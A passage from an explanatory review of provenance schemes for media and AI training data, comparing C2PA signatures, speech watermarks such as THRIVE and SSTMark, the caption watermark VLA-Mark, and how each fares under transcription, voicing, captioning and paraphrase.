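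Someone got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's validators still showed the signature as valid, while another company's showed it as invalid.

Expiry is a bigger problem for training data, because developers use some datasets for many years. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A transcript with an accurate provenance record could likewise become unverifiable while still in use.

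These faults can be fixed. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 of C2PA adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They still advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence or journalism.

### Watermarks in the sound

Most speech watermarks make tiny changes to the sound. Ordinary compression does little harm to the better ones. A harder test is to run the speech through an AI model that rebuilds it, because the rebuilt speech sounds much the same but may lack the details that carried the watermark.

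In *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present THRIVE, a watermark designed to survive reconstruction by AI models. It puts a 16-bit number into synthetic speech as a model generates it, so a company could give each customer a different number. They built it into two speech generators and set the detector to flag 1 percent of unmarked speech by mistake. The detector found all the marked speech after MP3 or Opus compression. After five AI-based compression methods, it found between 23 and 99 percent, depending on the method and the generator. For AudioSeal, an established watermark, detection was below 1 percent after all five.

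Identifying the customer is harder than detecting the mark. With 10,000 possible customers, THRIVE identified the correct one at least 93 percent of the time after ordinary processing, but only 27 to 39 percent of the time after an AI model had rebuilt the speech.

An audio watermark's robustness doesn't help once someone transcribes the recording, because the transcript doesn't contain the watermark. A developer can train on the transcript without having to remove anything. If another program reads the transcript aloud, the new recording won't contain the original watermark either, though it may contain one from that program.

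### SSTMark

Chu, Chen and Lu (2026), in *SSTMark*, put the watermark in the words instead. Their system marks synthetic speech in four steps:

1. Whisper transcribes the speech.
2. A program gives each word a code of 0 or 1, which it calculates from the word, the word before it and a secret key. In ordinary text, about half the codes are 1.
3. Where the code is 0, the program looks for a synonym that has a code of 1 and fits the sentence, and swaps it in if it finds one.
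4. A text-to-speech model reads the new text in a copy of the original voice.

To check a recording, the detector transcribes it, recalculates the codes with the same key and tests whether there are too many 1s.

The table shows how much marked speech each detector found when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of unmarked speech. The signal edits included noise, filtering, echo and speed changes. The clips averaged about 40 seconds.

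| Watermark | Carried by | Unaltered speech | After signal edits | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSTMark | Words | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Timbre | Sound | 100% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| AudioSeal | Sound | 100% | 78.2% | 62.6% |
| WavMark | Sound | 100% | 68.9% | 25.7% |

SSTMark beat the best of three sound watermarks by 4.6 percentage points after signal edits and by 16.9 points after compression. On unaltered speech it did worse than all three, probably because some clips had too few words that could be replaced with synonyms.

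The averages depend heavily on which edits the researchers chose. Timbre was close to perfect on every signal edit except added noise, where it fell as low as 4.1 percent, so SSTMark's lead there comes entirely from noisy recordings. AudioSeal survived an AI compression method called EnCodec 99.7 percent of the time in these tests but only 0.3 percent of the time in the THRIVE tests, presumably because the two teams used different compression settings or scored the mark differently.

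The 91 percent figure for unaltered speech is the most useful one for modality laundering. The detector always works from a new transcript, so every result in SSTMark's row also tests whether the mark survives conversion from speech to text. When Chu and colleagues replaced Whisper with another transcription program, average detection after edits fell to between 84 and 85 percent.

SSTMark does, however, change the speaker's words. The marked transcripts scored 0.588 against the originals on BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words and gives identical texts a score of 1. Their meaning stayed much closer, with a score of 0.961 on an automatic measure of similarity. These changes would probably be acceptable in a voice assistant's weather report, but they would be unacceptable in a poem or a quotation.

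If a lecturer used SSTMark on a recording of herself, it would change her words and replace her voice with a synthetic copy. She could perhaps mark her script with the same synonym method instead and read it aloud, though she would have to follow it closely.

Chu and colleagues also tried an attack that repeatedly queries the detector and adjusts the sound until the detector no longer finds the mark. The attack removed SSTMark's mark only by badly distorting the speech, whereas it removed AudioSeal's with little audible damage. But an attacker who knows how SSTMark works would reword the transcript instead of altering the sound, and the paper reports no test of paraphrasing.

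### How many words can change?

The detection formula gives a rough idea of what paraphrasing would do. The detector calculates

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/N)

where N is the number of words it scores and p is the share with a code of 1. A higher z is stronger evidence of a mark. In theory, a threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts, and a threshold of 3.09 wrongly flags 0.1 percent.

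If a marked passage has 200 words and 62 percent of the codes are 1, z is 0.12 / 0.0354, or 3.39, which is above both thresholds.

If the transcription program gets 10 percent of the words wrong, some of the codes become random. Each code depends on two neighbouring words and is reliable only if both are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The share of 1s falls from 62 to about 59.7 percent, and z falls to 2.75. The detector can still find the mark at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but not at 0.1 percent.

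A paraphrase that replaced half the words at random would leave only a quarter of the pairs intact. On 200 words, z would be about 0.85, which is too low to be evidence of a watermark. But z grows with the square root of N, so with 3,200 words it would be back at 3.39. An hour's lecture has about 9,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace, so a detector might still find the mark in a light paraphrase of the whole lecture, but not in a one-page summary. A language model that restructures every sentence would probably leave far fewer than a quarter of the pairs.

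The same arithmetic explains why short clips are difficult. With only 50 words, z would be 1.70 even with a perfect transcript. Chu and colleagues name short speech as the main remaining problem.

### Watermarks in descriptions of pictures

A developer can watermark the descriptions that its vision-language model writes of pictures. *VLA-Mark* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a common text watermark that makes the model slightly favour words on a secret, changing list. An ordinary version might push the model away from "mountain" when the picture shows a mountain. VLA-Mark avoids this by adding words that match the picture to the list, especially when the model is confident about the next word.

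Across tests on four models, VLA-Mark scored an AUC of 0.988 (guessing scores 0.5). The paper also reports 96.1 percent resilience to attacks such as paraphrasing and swapping in synonyms. That resilience is surprisingly high, since Young and colleagues warn that paraphrasing can defeat every kind of text watermark. The watermark may survive because a paraphrase of a picture's description still has to name the same objects, and VLA-Mark favours those words. But a person describing the picture would use many of them too, which could increase false alarms.

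VLA-Mark also can't show whose picture a caption describes. Its watermark is first added when the model writes the caption, so it can show only which company's model wrote the text. An AI company could use it to find its model's captions in a rival's dataset. A photographer would need a record linking each caption to its picture, because a watermark in her pixels would not carry over into the caption.

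### Checking millions of documents

Like safety filters, watermark detectors can raise more false alarms than true ones when their targets are rare. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) give an example with a million documents, 1,000 of them watermarked. A detector that finds 90 percent of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would flag 900 marked documents and 999 unmarked ones, so only 47.4 percent of the flagged documents would be marked.

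At the 1 percent false alarm rate in the table, only about one in twelve of SSTMark's accusations would be right.

Using a separate key for each customer makes false alarms more likely. If a detector tries 100 keys, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false match, about 63 percent of unmarked documents will match at least one. To check older content, the company must also keep every old key and record which version of its software each one belongs to.

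Watermarks are more useful for examining one suspicious dataset, because the company can pool weak evidence from thousands of transcripts, provided the transcripts aren't copies of one another.

Phan and colleagues also criticise researchers for mostly testing one change at a time. A lecture might be transcribed, translated and summarised before anyone trains a model on it, and each step could weaken the watermark further. Their review covers only text and leaves watermarks that combine text with images or audio to future work.

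### Results by scheme and conversion

In the table, voicing means having a program read text aloud, and captioning means describing a picture or video in words. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described here measured the result, so the cell gives only the likely outcome.

| Scheme | Transcription | Voicing | Captioning | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | Lost unless the software signs a new one (untested) | Lost unless the software signs a new one (untested) | Lost unless the software signs a new one (untested) | Lost unless the software signs a new one (untested) |
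| Watermark in sound or pixels | Lost (untested) | Does not apply to text | Lost (untested) | Does not apply to text |
| SSTMark | 91% detected in unaltered speech | Survives one voicing, as part of the same test | Lost (untested) | Weakened or lost (untested) |
| VLA-Mark | Does not apply to recordings | Probably survives if someone transcribes the speech again (untested) | Marks the caption but does not identify the picture | 96.1% resilience reported for a group of attacks that includes paraphrasing |
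| Fingerprint in a registry | No match unless the registry also holds a transcript (untested) | No match unless the registry also holds a recording of the same voice (untested) | No match (untested) | Unlikely to match (untested) |
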